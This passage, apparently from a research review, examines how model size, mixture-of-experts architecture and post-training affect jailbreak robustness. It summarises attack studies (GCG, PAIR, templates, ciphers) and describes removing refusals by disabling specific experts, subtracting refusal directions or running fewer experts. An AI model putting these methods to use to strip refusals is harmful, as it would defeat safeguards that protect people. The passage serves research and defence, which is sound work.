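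Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150, well below the 784 pixels in each image, so the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The match is rough, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

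Later work has relaxed the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proved the same rate for inputs with more frequent extreme values, provided there are enough examples for the model's size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound is smaller, about √(n/p). Without the factor d, this bound no longer implies that a smooth fit needs far more parameters than a rough one.

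### Why the law doesn't settle the question for refusal

The Lipschitz constant measures a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, but most jailbreaks make large changes. An attacker who puts a request inside a role-play replaces most of the input. A model with a low Lipschitz constant could still answer the new prompt, because that prompt is far from anything in the safety training.

Language models probably don't meet the noise condition in pretraining either. DeepSeek-V3 had 22 training tokens for each of its total parameters, too many for the model to memorise most of the unpredictable part of the text. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer could avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Safety training uses far fewer examples, so a model could memorise noise there, but the law would then require few parameters. With 100,000 examples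 and an effective dimension of 1,000, for instance, nd is 100 million, less than the parameter count of even a very small chat model.

The law is also only a lower bound, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of network stayed fragile however many parameters it had. Where the law applies, distillation can't avoid it, because the bound covers every function the student could represent, regardless of which teacher it learns from.

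For an MoE model, it isn't clear whether p should be the total or the active parameters. Because compute doesn't appear in the law, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* whether parameters that add no compute can improve robustness. For DeepSeek-V3, counting all 671 billion parameters gives a bound 4.3 times lower than counting only the 37 billion active ones.

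Read literally, p counts every trainable parameter, which favours using the total. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for networks in which most parameters are zero. It replaces p with the number of non-zero parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) added a term for how much the choice of non-zero parameters depends on the training data. Neither version describes an MoE model, which keeps all its parameters and uses different ones for each token. The original theorem doesn't fit well either, because a slight change in the router's parameters can switch a token to a different expert, which violates the first assumption.

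### What happened when researchers varied the size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size directly. They made classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The six tasks were to detect spam, judge film reviews, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and find the longer of two words. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to an input the model had classified correctly and succeeded if the model's answer changed.

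Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

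Howe and colleagues also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, and here each larger model was more robust than the last. They suggest this is because the chat models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it.

Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute, because each round used more. They were also more robust when the attack tokens came slightly before the end of the text, though no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

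Attackers can use more compute too. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and a large enough model might take more compute to attack than to defend. That possibility is extrapolated from one task and models with at most 12 billion parameters.

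### What newer tests add

Pythia dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and most of Howe and colleagues' results concern classifiers without safety training. Newer studies of chat models have produced conflicting results on the effect of size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports the largest effect. Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain words and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the models.

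| Model | Total parameters | Plain request | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion (MoE) | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (MoE) | 1.8% | 12.0% |

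Robustness improves steeply with size within Qwen2.5, but size predicts it poorly across model families. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, did better than Mixtral, which has twelve times as many parameters. The templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by roughly 6 to 18 in all twelve models, and this increase had little relation to size. The large models therefore did better mostly because they were already less likely to answer the request without a template.

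Other studies found a weaker link between size and robustness. *JailBound* (2026) found no steady trend with size in any model family; attacks succeeded most often against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters, but that post-training mattered more than size overall. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models and also found that size mattered less than training and reasoning ability.

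The large improvement Pal found between 7 and 72 billion parameters doesn't fit this pattern, but Pal also ran the two models differently. Models below 8 billion parameters ran locally with 4-bit numbers, while larger ones ran on commercial services, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of rounding.

Among the most capable models, general ability is a weak predictor of robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with results from a public competition to attack AI agents. Scores on the science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into them.

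### Measuring the attacker's effort in compute

An attack success rate is the same whether a jailbreak works on the first try or the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also counted the operations that each attack uses. For JailBroken, they counted the operations needed to generate the target model's reply and have the judge evaluate it. PAIR also requires operations for its second model. GCG runs a backward pass and evaluates 128 candidate strings at every step, so one step against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 180 trillion operations for an input of 100 tokens.

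The table gives the average compute per request, in trillions of operations, needed to reach a 50% success rate against Qwen2.5. The success rate after ten queries is in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

Attacking the largest model with GCG took 20 times as much compute as attacking the smallest, but with JailBroken it took only 2.8 times as much. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from running a model with about 15 times as many parameters. An attacker can save some of this compute by finding an attack string on a small model and using it on a larger one. Strings found on Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model.

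Post-training made more difference than model size to the compute needed for JailBroken, the attack that needs the least. In Tulu 3, the first stage of post-training, which used sample conversations, raised that compute from 9 to 52 trillion operations. The two later stages lowered it to 41 and then 26. The first stage multiplied it by 5.7, about twice the gain from making Qwen2.5 fifteen times as large.

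For Qwen3-4B, the extra safety training raised the compute needed for the PAIR attack from 31 to 45 trillion operations and for JailBroken from 21 to 25 trillion. GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the original model, but it did against the safety-trained version, using 189 trillion operations. Protection was also uneven across subjects. JailBroken needed about five times as much compute to get answers to requests about harassment as to requests about cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, it produced more harmful answers per operation than before the extra training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the safety data covered some subjects much better than others.

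All these costs are tiny in absolute terms. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached while training V3, 400 trillion operations take about 1.2 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent, so making a small open model somewhat more expensive to attack won't deter anyone.

A developer can also use compute to improve robustness after training, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), forty people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and the model was clearly easiest to break at the lowest level. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust and that longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini.

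### Which savings put robustness at risk

None of this evidence links robustness to the amount of pretraining compute. Using a better optimizer or lower precision makes pretraining cheaper without changing the number of parameters, and an MoE model usually has more parameters. These methods could still weaken a model in other ways, but not by removing computation that is necessary for robustness. The exception is saving money by training a very small model, since models below about 4 billion parameters tend to be easier to attack.

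Cutting adversarial or safety training is riskier and saves much less. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute for adversarial training, which reduced an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The same share of DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost would be $56. A chatbot faces far more varied attacks than a spam filter and would need much more adversarial training, but even a thousand times as much would add only 1% to the cost.

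Staff and testing are more tempting places to save money. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes of expert work to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, and over 7 hours for another released six months later. It credits such progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks.

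## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to fool than dense ones?

There is no good evidence that MoE models are easier to fool in general. In the best-matched experiment, on image classifiers, an MoE model resisted attacks slightly better than a dense one. The closest comparisons for jailbreaks gave mixed results. In one pair of Qwen models, the MoE version was much easier to jailbreak than the dense one, while in a newer pair the two were nearly equal.

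The main reason to expect MoE models to be easier to fool is that an attacker may be able to change which experts process an input by altering it slightly. Each expert also learns only from the tokens it receives, so if most refusal examples went to a few experts, an attacker might get a harmful answer by steering a request to the others.

On the other hand, an MoE model has more parameters than a dense model that uses the same compute. According to the law of robustness, this should help if the relevant number is the total, not just the parameters used for each input. Each expert also handles only some of the inputs, so it may be able to fit them with a simpler, smoother function.

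### When a mixture is provably smoother

Puigcerver and colleagues analysed a simplified MoE layer in which every expert runs and the router only sets their weights. This layer has no jumps, so it can have a finite Lipschitz constant. They proved that the constant is at most the sum of two parts. One is the largest Lipschitz constant of any single expert. The other comes from the router, and for two experts it is the largest value, over all inputs, of

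p(1 − p) × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖r₁ − r₂‖

Here p is the first expert's weight, f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the experts' outputs, and ‖r₁ − r₂‖ is the distance between the router's lists of numbers for the two experts. Suppose that distance is 10.

| Weight of expert 1 | Outputs of the experts | Router's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 and −1 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 and −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.25 |

The router's part is large only when two experts have similar weights and very different outputs. Even then, the layer may not be fragile, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

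Puigcerver and colleagues also compared the smoothness of the experts with that of a single dense model. They assumed that each training example goes to an expert chosen in advance and that each expert is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Suppose one group of inputs varies only in its first number and another only in its second, and the right output is always three times the number that varies. A dense model needs the weights (3, 3), which have a length of about 4.2, while two experts need only (3, 0) and (0, 3), each with a length of 3. In general, if E experts handle perpendicular groups of data and have weights of equal length, their Lipschitz constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E, or about 5.7 for 32 experts. The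 law of robustness allows an improvement of this size for a model with E times as many parameters.

The advantage shrinks as the groups of data overlap, and it can reverse. Suppose the right output is 1 for the inputs 2 and −2, and a different expert handles each input. The experts need weights of 0.5 and −0.5, while the dense model's best single weight is 0. The dense model is then perfectly smooth, but only because it has learned nothing and outputs 0 for every input.

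The √E result assumes fixed routing, which an attacker can't change, so it doesn't address the main argument against MoE models. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) found that, under random noise, a sparse model can be more robust than a dense one when the router still picks the right experts, but can be less robust when the noise sends inputs to the wrong ones.

How easily the routing changes depends on the router's design. *L2R* (2026) added a little random noise to the inputs of several routers. An ordinary router kept the same first-choice expert 97% of the time. A router that first compressed its input did so only 67% of the time, but limiting how much the input's size could affect the scores raised this to 98%. An attacker who searches for the most damaging change would switch experts more often than random noise does.

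### Attacks on image classifiers

In 2022, Puigcerver and colleagues tested these ideas on two image classifiers from Google, the dense ViT-B/32 and V-MoE-B/32. V-MoE-B/32 has the same basic design but replaces every second feed-forward network with 32 experts, two of which run for each patch of the image. Both models were trained on the same images with nearly the same recipe, then trained further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

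The main attack, PGD, changes an image's pixels in 40 small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. No pixel can change by more than a set limit. The MoE model made fewer mistakes than the dense one over a wide range of limits, and it still made fewer when both models had adversarial training.

The attacks did change the routing. On a scale from 0 (the same experts) to 1 (entirely different ones), the change in one early layer reached about 0.2 with PGD and 0.5 with AutoPGD, a stronger version. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because experts with similar router scores gave similar outputs, which would keep the router's part of the formula small. They also tried to make some experts drop tokens by overloading them, but this gave the attacker no significant advantage.

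The MoE model's lead probably reflects its better overall accuracy. Before any attack, it misclassified 17.8% of ImageNet photographs, against 19.3% for the dense model. It also needed 12.4 billion operations per image, 39% more than the dense model's 8.9 billion. A larger dense model, which used 17.9 billion, roughly matched the MoE model both with and without attacks. The MoE model was therefore more robust for the computation it used, but not clearly more robust than an equally accurate dense model.

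On the original training images, adding experts improved robustness only up to 16 experts. After the extra training on ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts were about equally robust.

#### What adversarial training adds

Later work on image classifiers found that the benefit of MoE layers depends on how the model is trained. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) added MoE layers to ResNets, an older type of image network, and trained them to sort small pictures into 100 classes. The MoE layers improved robustness little or not at all with ordinary training, but the best MoE versions were clearly more robust than the dense network with adversarial training.

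In some of these models the router collapsed and sent most images to a few experts. Some of those experts, used alone for every image, resisted attacks better than the whole MoE model and beat the dense network by up to 7.5 percentage points. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. If so, experts trained on few attacks could be weak points.

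Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, saw this problem during adversarial training. Accuracy suddenly dropped when the router switched to an expert that had not learned to resist attacks. They solved it by also training the router's next choice of expert to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. This raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point. The method strengthened the MoE model, but they had no dense model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the MoE model started out weaker.

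Their tests also suggest that a standard attack can make an MoE model look more robust than it is. The table shows accuracy under three versions of PGD for a model with four experts and no adversarial training. All three versions used the same limit on pixel changes, and accuracy was measured on the whole model.

| Part of the model the attack was designed to mislead | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
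| Whole model | 52.5% |
| Router only | 54.7% |
| Experts only | 3.1% |

The whole-model attack could have made the same changes as the experts-only attack, so its much weaker result means it failed to find them. A stronger set of attacks on the whole model cut accuracy to 14.3%. The gap between the whole-model and experts-only attacks was much smaller on a second set of images with a different network, where they left accuracy at 34.5% and 29.2%, respectively. Puigcerver and colleagues attacked only the whole model, so they may have overestimated its robustness, although AutoPGD gave the same ranking as PGD.

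### Early tests on language models

*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2024) compared three small MoE language models with dense ones that had about as many active parameters, or slightly more. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The adversarial version used human-written examples that strong language models got wrong. Before testing, every model was trained on both ordinary and adversarial examples.

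| Dense model | MoE model | Ordinary accuracy, dense and MoE | Adversarial accuracy, dense and MoE | Adversarial gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Switch-base-32 | 90.1% and 91.1% | 48.3% and 50.4% | 2.1 points |
| Pythia-410M | MoLM-350M-K2 | 87.8% and 89.1% | 45.5% and 48.1% | 2.6 points |
| OpenLlama-3B | LlamaMoE-3B-K2 | 92.2% and 92.4% | 55.3% and 57.2% | 2.0 points |

Chen and colleagues argue that the MoE models' extra parameters may not be the only cause of the gains, since the gains were larger on adversarial examples than on ordinary ones. But accuracy on ordinary examples was already around 90%, which left less room for improvement. Switch made about 10% fewer errors than T5 on ordinary examples, but only 4% fewer on adversarial ones. The pattern was similar for MoLM compared with Pythia. Only LlamaMoE reduced errors by a larger share on the adversarial examples.

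Switch and T5 are well matched because they learned from the same pretraining data and use about the same number of parameters per token. MoLM and Pythia were trained on similar but not identical data. LlamaMoE and OpenLlama are poorly matched. LlamaMoE's developers made it by splitting up the dense 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and training it further, whereas OpenLlama is a separate 3-billion-parameter model.

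These results are also only distantly related to jailbreaks. Nobody designed the adversarial examples to exploit the models in the table, and the right answers had nothing to do with harm. The results show that small MoE models did slightly better on tricky questions, which could just mean that they were better at the task.

### Jailbreaks of two Qwen pairs

For newer chat models, one of the closest comparisons is between two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, an MoE model with 35 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters and a dense model with 27 billion. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same 403 harmful requests, first in plain words and then in 19 other forms, including persuasive arguments, translations and ciphers. The table shows how often each model complied when given no special instructions.

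| Form of the request | Dense, 27 billion | MoE, 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| Average of all 19 other forms | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Logical argument for complying | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| False description of the purpose | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Persuasion with evidence | 45.2% | 43.9% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| Atbash cipher | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The overall difference is small. The 0.8-point gap on plain requests amounts to about three requests out of 403. The MoE model was clearly weaker only on the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It complied with about 52 of those requests, against 19 for the dense model. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for the fact that 19 forms of request were compared, but it adds only about 0.4 points to the overall average.

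The MoE model may have complied with more encoded requests because it was better at decoding them, rather than because its refusals are weaker. A model has to decode a request before it can comply with it. Barmina and colleagues think that the dense model often failed to decode them, which would explain why it complied with so few. Counting how many messages each model decoded correctly would help to separate the two explanations.

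*SAFEX* (2025), which mainly studies which experts refusal depends on, got a very different result with an older pair of Qwen models. It compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 3.3 billion active parameters, with the dense Qwen3-32B. The jailbreaks included rewording harmful requests and putting them in a misleading context.

| Model | Refusals, plain requests | Refusals, jailbreaks | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the original rate |
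|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 93.6% | 45.2% | 48.4 | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 92.6% | 64.8% | 27.8 | 30% |

*SAFEX* gives the falls in refusal rate as 48.4% and 27.8%, but these are percentage points. The MoE model lost about half of its refusals and the dense model less than a third. Refusal rates also don't show how many of the other answers were harmful.

*SAFEX* attributes the difference to the MoE architecture, but its comparison can't establish that because the study doesn't check whether Alibaba gave the two models the same post-training. A difference in post-training could easily account for the gap of about 20 points under jailbreaks. In the Tulu 3 experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, later stages of post-training raised one attack's success rate by 40 points in a single dense model.

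The Qwen3.5 comparison has the same weakness, since *PSYCHOSAFE* doesn't describe how Alibaba trained either model. The overall results could be similar because better safety training offset the effect of architecture. Still, both pairs compare an MoE model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token with a dense model of roughly the same total size. If that difference always made jailbreaks much easier, the newer pair should have shown a larger gap. But the two studies used different attacks, so the newer models could still differ more under the jailbreaks in *SAFEX*.

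Both comparisons also favour the dense model because it uses more training compute per token. The dense Qwen3.5 model needs about nine times as much as the MoE one, by the rule of six operations per active parameter. A dense model that matched the MoE model's compute per token would have only about 3 billion parameters, and models that small tend to be easier to attack.

### The missing experiment

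No study appears to have trained a dense and an MoE language model from scratch on the same data, given both the same safety training, and then tried to jailbreak them. Two of the studies above did part of this.

Chen and colleagues trained MoLM, LlamaMoE and their dense counterparts on the same general instructions, with no safety examples. The MoE models' answers to harmful requests were about as harmful as the dense models'. When the researchers added the same 500 safety examples to each model's training, the MoE models improved more. But the researchers tested the models only on harmful requests without jailbreaks.

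Barmina and colleagues trained both Qwen3.5 models on the same 7,019 sample refusals, which covered subjects such as self-harm and weapons. Across all the reworded requests and three system prompts, the MoE model then complied 25 times out of 22,971 and the dense model 9 times. Both rates are too close to zero to show which model is more robust. On a separate set of unsafe requests, the same training lowered both models' refusal rates by similar amounts, from 59.5% to 19.0% for the MoE model and from 59.0% to 17.0% for the dense model.

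A fully matched test need not be expensive. Pretraining a pair like the MoE and dense models in *Towards Greater Leverage* would cost about $70,000 at the training speed and chip rental price assumed for DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could then give both models the same safety training and attack them in the same way. They would need to repeat the safety training several times to check that any difference between the models was larger than the normal variation between runs.

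## Does refusal in a mixture-of-experts model depend on a few experts?

Refusal depends on some experts more than others, but a few experts rarely account for most of it. In four mixture-of-experts models, disabling fewer than 1% of the experts removed about a quarter of the refusals. Running fewer experts to save time also weakened refusal in three of nine models. Running all the experts at the start of each answer largely restored it.

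The concentration hypothesis is that refusal depends mostly on a small number of experts. If so, anything that keeps those experts from running could make the model unsafe, including a jailbreak that changes the routing, further training, or a setting that saves compute. The hypothesis predicts that disabling these experts would remove most refusals but leave the model otherwise working, and that disabling the same number of other experts, chosen at random, would change little.

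Dense models also have a simple weak point. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting a single direction from a dense model's internal state stops it from refusing. An MoE model has a distinct weak point because its router can leave out an expert that refusal depends on.

### Disabling the experts that harmful requests use most

*SAFEX* looked for these experts by counting how often the router selected each one on plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless requests. Because a single count could depend on the particular prompts, the researchers drew several random samples from each group, listed the most-used experts for each sample, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list.

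*SAFEX* treats experts on the list for both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks as detectors of harmful content. It treats experts on the list only for plain harmful requests as controllers of refusal, on the theory that a jailbreak works by routing the request around them. A simple classifier was better at separating harmful from harmless prompts when it used a detector's output than when it used a random nearby expert's. To test the controllers, the researchers stopped the router from selecting them and sent the plain harmful requests again.

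| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 24% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 28% |

The 22-percentage-point fall in Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate is a large effect for 0.2% of the experts, but about three quarters of the refusals remained in every model.

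The experiment also has no control run that disables the same number of randomly chosen experts. The definition of a controller ignores the harmless requests, and *SAFEX* notes that harmless and plain harmful requests use similar experts, so some "controllers" may be experts that the model uses for any ordinary prompt. Disabling them could make answers worse in general, and a garbled answer counts as a lost refusal even if it contains no useful information.

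### Why the most-used experts may not matter most

An expert can run often and still be easy to replace. Song and Zheng (2026) illustrate this in *RAZOR*, which presents a method for permanently removing experts. Suppose three experts with equal weights output 8, 3 and 10, so the layer outputs their average, 7. All three run equally often, but removing the first changes the average by 0.5, the second by 2, and the third by 1.5.

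Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, compared frequency of use with a second measure, sensitivity, which is how much the model's error in predicting a prompt's text would change if the router's numbers for an expert changed slightly. They ranked the experts by how much each measure differed between 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They then disabled the top-ranked experts and labelled the model's answers to 100 other harmful requests by hand.

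The table shows the largest number of experts they disabled in each model. In the last column, they chose experts by frequency but took the same number from each layer as in the sensitivity test, so the experts' depth can't explain the difference.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | After, chosen by sensitivity | After, chosen by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
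| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 | 93 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 of 256 | 58 | 56 | 56 |

Choosing which experts to disable by sensitivity removed more refusals than choosing by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random choices in all 25. Within each comparison, every method disabled the same number of experts. None of the answers were garbled, so real answers had replaced the lost refusals.

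These results support a weak form of the concentration hypothesis, since some experts clearly matter more to refusal than others. The strong form fails in four of the five models, which kept at least 72% of their refusals. Only OLMoE, a small open model, lost most of its refusals, and it had refused just 34 requests before any experts were disabled. Disabling more experts didn't always remove more refusals. Mixtral lost nine refusals with five experts disabled but only two with eleven disabled.

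Sensitivity may not identify the experts most important to refusal. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 57 experts chosen by sensitivity had about the same effect as the 12 in *SAFEX*, although the two studies used different requests. Sensitivity is based on predicting the prompt's text, which is only indirectly related to refusing. A better measure might show that refusal depends on fewer experts.

### How much of refusal is outside the experts

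In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) extended the method of Arditi and colleagues to three MoE models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. To find a refusal direction, they subtracted a layer's average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. Subtracting this direction while the model ran made it answer 66–94% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

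They then calculated a direction from the output of one expert instead of the whole layer. The best expert they found in any layer recovered 78% of the whole-layer effect on average. When they searched only the layer and token position used by the whole-layer method, the best expert recovered 54%, and all the experts in that layer together recovered 61%. The rest of the signal must come from that layer's attention or from the output carried forward from earlier layers.

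System prompts that told the model to be safe widened this gap. At the fixed location, the expert-level methods recovered 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt and just under half with one. In Mixtral, a single expert's share fell from 49% to 1% with the longer safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues, who did not test attention separately, suggest that the experts hold refusals learned in training while attention applies instructions from the prompt.

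The 78% figure measures how well a signal found in one expert's output can be used to suppress refusal. That signal may have come from earlier layers, so the model would not necessarily lose 78% of its refusals without that expert.

Marbut and colleagues also found that frequency of use is an unreliable guide to which experts matter for refusal. In GPT-OSS, experts selected unusually often for harmful prompts gave better refusal directions than randomly chosen experts, but this was not true in Mixtral or OLMoE. Even in GPT-OSS, the apparent concentration largely disappeared when they counted all four experts selected for each token instead of only the top one.

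### Dropping experts for speed

Companies that run MoE models sometimes use fewer experts per token to speed up answers, without intending to change the model's behaviour. This helps when a chip is serving few users, because it reads fewer parameters from memory. Earlier work recommended keeping about two thirds of the selected experts, because this barely affects accuracy.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how this setting affects refusal. They sent nine models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside jailbreak templates, and used a trained classifier to judge the answers. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the models under a template that tells the model not to apologise or refuse. The second column shows whether the model rescales the selected experts' weights to a fixed total.

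| Model | Weights rescaled | Experts kept | All experts | Fewer experts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | 65.0% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | No | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | 33.7% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | 50.2% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | 42.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Yes | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | 6.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | 5.8% | −4.2 |
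| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | 81.6% | −5.3 |

Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, so a company that tested only accuracy would have missed the problem. The other two models became significantly less safe only when the researchers dropped more experts.

Human labellers confirmed the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE on a sample of answers, but found it was smaller. Clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points, or 17.0 points including partly harmful ones. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, clearly harmful answers rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. The effect also depends on the prompt, and with plain requests the success rate for Qwen1.5-MoE didn't change.

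#### Missing experts or weaker experts

All five models that don't rescale the weights became less safe when the researchers dropped enough experts. Of the four models that rescale them, only Qwen3-30B-A3B became less safe, and only when it ran two of its eight experts. Its accuracy also collapsed at that setting.

Suppose four selected experts have weights of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60. Dropping the last one reduces the total to 0.55, so the routed experts as a group contribute less to the layer's output. Rescaling prevents this by raising the remaining weights so that they add up to 0.60 again.

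The researchers separated the two effects. Lowering the total weight without removing any expert made all three affected models less safe. Removing experts while restoring the total weight made only Qwen1.5-MoE less safe. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the harm therefore came mainly from a weaker contribution by the routed experts as a group rather than from the loss of a few special ones. DeepSeek-V3 rescales its weights, so it may be less vulnerable, but the study tested no model larger than 57 billion parameters.

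#### Why the start of the answer matters

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which determine whether the model begins to refuse or to comply. When Qwen1.5-MoE used fewer experts, 101 of its answers became harmful, and 92 of those differed from the original answer at the first token. Using fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE.

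The remedy, SafeStart, runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to fewer. With SafeStart, the attack success rate changed by −0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, +1.3 for OLMoE and +0.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On 889 new requests, using fewer experts without SafeStart raised the rate by 5.8 to 21.4 points, and SafeStart reduced the rise to 0.6 to 2.6 points. Using about two thirds of the experts made text generation 15–28% faster with eight requests at a time, and SafeStart kept at least 85% of that gain.

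SafeStart protects less well when the model decides later whether to refuse. Under a template that dictates the opening words of the answer, the attack success rate on Ling-lite rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 points without it. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat SafeStart.

Permanently removing experts also saves memory, but studies of it often don't test refusal. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) removed half the experts from GPT-OSS 20B, and its safety score, which combines tests of gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement, fell only from 58.2 to 56.1. Removing half the experts at random gave a safety score of 57.8, even though scores on science and medical questions fell sharply, so the safety score hardly depends on which experts are removed. Song and Zheng tested their pruned models on nine tasks,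 including mathematics and programming, but none measured refusal.

### When safety training changes the routing

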